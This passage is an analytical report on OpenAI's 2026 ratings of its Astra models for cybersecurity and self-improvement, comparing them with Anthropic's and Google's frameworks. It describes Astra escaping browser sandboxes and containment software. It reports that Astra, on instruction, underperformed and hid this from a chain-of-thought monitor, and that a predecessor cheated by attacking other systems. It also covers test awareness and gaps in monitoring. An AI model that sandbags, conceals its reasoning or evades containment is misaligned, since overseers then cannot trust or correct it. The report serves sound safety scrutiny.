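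| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | Threshold |
| Extended monitoring from Astra's training and tests to all its use of tools | Threshold |
| Delayed Astra's release | Threshold |
| Held back its largest training runs | Both |

The last row is the hardest to assign. In August, OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down and said that before continuing its largest run, it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

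The threshold therefore caused less of the slowdown than the headlines implied, but it still had its own effect. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in alone gave OpenAI no particular reason to hold back that model's release. But without the break-in, OpenAI might have taken longer to decide whether its test results put Astra close to Critical, and to act on them.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

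The Critical threshold covers attacking well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes the most direct evidence, which came from letting the model attack real products in a laboratory. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard research tools and a goal. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it.

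After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some protections that ordinary users have. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

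In automated testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. But on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen many of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

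Other tests also showed a large improvement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking out of containment software like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

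Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran the first two tests. It saw Astra break into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used that result to keep Astra at High, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the company described its own experts' success against only one browser and one operating system. It could have asked for more evidence and released the model in the meantime. OpenAI did not use this respectable argument for the lower rating, just as it had passed up a lower rating it could have defended for ChatGPT agent in 2025.

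### Safeguards and limits on access

The Critical rating required OpenAI to guard against the risk that people would use Astra to attack others and the risk that Astra would do damage nobody asked for. The second risk exists inside the company too, so the safeguards had to start before release. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, limited who could reach them, and made new versions pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. Automatic monitors check Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alert staff who can stop the task. In August, OpenAI said its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

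The first safeguard for outside users is refusal. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers then check what gets through and can block an answer while Astra is writing it. If an account looks risky, Astra refuses a wider range of requests.

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks. Part of that search took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. This work revealed new ways to make Astra help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

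Vetted security workers can get more help from Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue, because defenders often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. The standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration exploit, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced security work.

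Ordinary customers use the same model, and only the safeguards keep them from using its dangerous abilities.

OpenAI warned that the restrictions would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the same abilities could help defenders fix serious weaknesses or make attackers more effective, according to Axios.

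### GPT-6.2 Astra and AI self-improvement

On November 17, eleven weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates it High in AI self-improvement, a first for a publicly released OpenAI model. It also rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

In September, OpenAI had found the first Astra below High in self-improvement. The system card for that model describes five tests:

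- Debugging OpenAI's own research experiments, where Astra fell short of the preset score for High.
- Writing fast low-level code for the company's own hardware.
- Shortening the training of a small language model on one chip. The best human solution cut the time by about 72%.
- Improving a small, openly available model within five hours, also on one chip.
- Solving 72 problems of the kind used in machine-learning competitions.

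Each test covers part of a research engineer's job, but none directly measures whether a model helps every researcher as much as an extra engineer would, which is what the High threshold requires. OpenAI acknowledged that success with the small language model does not show that a model can design and run the largest training projects. A model could do well on all five tests and still add little to the company's research if the bottleneck is deciding which experiments are worth running. It could also fail some of the tests and still speed up research a great deal.

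The High rating changed little about the release. The framework requires only security controls in this category, and OpenAI offered the model through ChatGPT, its coding product and its API. EconoTimes reported that the price for developers fell. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging". He thought the company's alignment checks and increased monitoring were worth something, but he did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

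Light rules for the release make some sense, since the main danger is that AI will speed up research inside the company faster than people can check it. A customer who uses the model to fix a website adds little to that risk. But that means the important date is when OpenAI's own researchers began using the model, which was before November 17. With Astra, the company warned the public 27 days before release that the model might be Critical. An equally early warning about self-improvement would have been at least as useful, because outsiders have no other way to learn what a company is using internally.

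The launch also showed how quickly a top rating can reach a model meant for everyday use. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, High in cybersecurity when it released the model on September 22. Eight weeks later it rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Sol as the company's choice for "everyday work".

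### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic restricted its most capable hacking model although no threshold required it to. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work, and said in the system card that the decision did not result from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In June, it released a safer version more widely. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

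Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold that requires safeguards, so the restriction came from a separate judgement about one model. People who doubt that frameworks matter can point to this case, since Anthropic limited a dangerous model on its own initiative, and for longer than OpenAI delayed Astra. The case also suggests that OpenAI might have restricted Astra's hacking abilities even without a Critical level. But Anthropic was free to decide differently, and outsiders would have had no written promise to hold it to.

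Anthropic's conclusions in 2026 were less dramatic in the areas where it has thresholds. It kept ASL-3 as a precaution and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level research threshold, which it removed soon afterward.

Google DeepMind's findings changed the least. The company judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, to be below all its CCLs. The model met the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had three months earlier, but after more testing the company again concluded that its model was still some distance below the cybersecurity CCL.

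These results are hard to compare with OpenAI's because the three companies' thresholds describe different abilities, rely on different tests and trigger different duties. For example, a model that reached Critical under OpenAI's framework would trigger no cybersecurity safeguards under Anthropic's policy.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

Supporters of the frameworks can argue that Astra's release is how the system is supposed to work, because a threshold commits a company to safeguards and was never a ban. If the safeguards are good enough, people can use the model for everything else it does, and security teams can use it to fix software flaws before attackers find them. Banning the sale of any model rated Critical would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to rate Astra only High, and Irregular's results would have helped it justify that rating.

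This is a good reason to think a threshold can be useful even if a model that reaches it is released. But the argument depends entirely on the safeguards, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

One concern is that OpenAI was setting the standard for safeguards while trying to meet it. Its framework had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had worked out which safeguards were good enough. In August, when OpenAI had not ruled out that Astra was Critical, it continued smaller-scale work on the model under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the promise did not yet apply because it had not found Astra to be Critical. On that reading the promise never applied, because OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, and the company had dissolved the team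 responsible for the framework in July, according to Constantin.

Outside testers also had little time. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra but could not complete its tests of the model working with tools. Astra would use tools to carry out an attack. The institute found that Astra could follow instructions about what to put in its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could leave out the evidence that monitors look for. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

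OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, whereas it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this without instructions, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This weakness affects the thresholds as well as the safeguards. When OpenAI concludes that a model is below Critical in biology, it assumes that the model's low scores reflect its real ability. That assumption is less reliable if a model can deliberately fail a test without being detected. Mowshowitz raised the same worry about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results.

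OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra showed little tendency to misbehave. The company recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving models nearly impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking other systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

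The post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that such results reassured OpenAI more than they should have, and that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. This concern deserves attention partly because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In a simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 8.8% of tasks, up from 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card cautioning that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

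OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. The monitor runs alongside Astra, so the model may complete a harmful action before the monitor steps in. For some requests from outside developers, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the task. OpenAI disclosed these limits itself. To carry out a large operation, an attacker would also have to get past the refusals, the classifiers and the account checks, probably many times.

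OpenAI's framework also has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so a later model could be far better at hacking than Astra without triggering anything new. The company would still have to judge each time whether its safeguards were sufficient, but neither it nor anyone else would have a written threshold for when the old ones were no longer enough.
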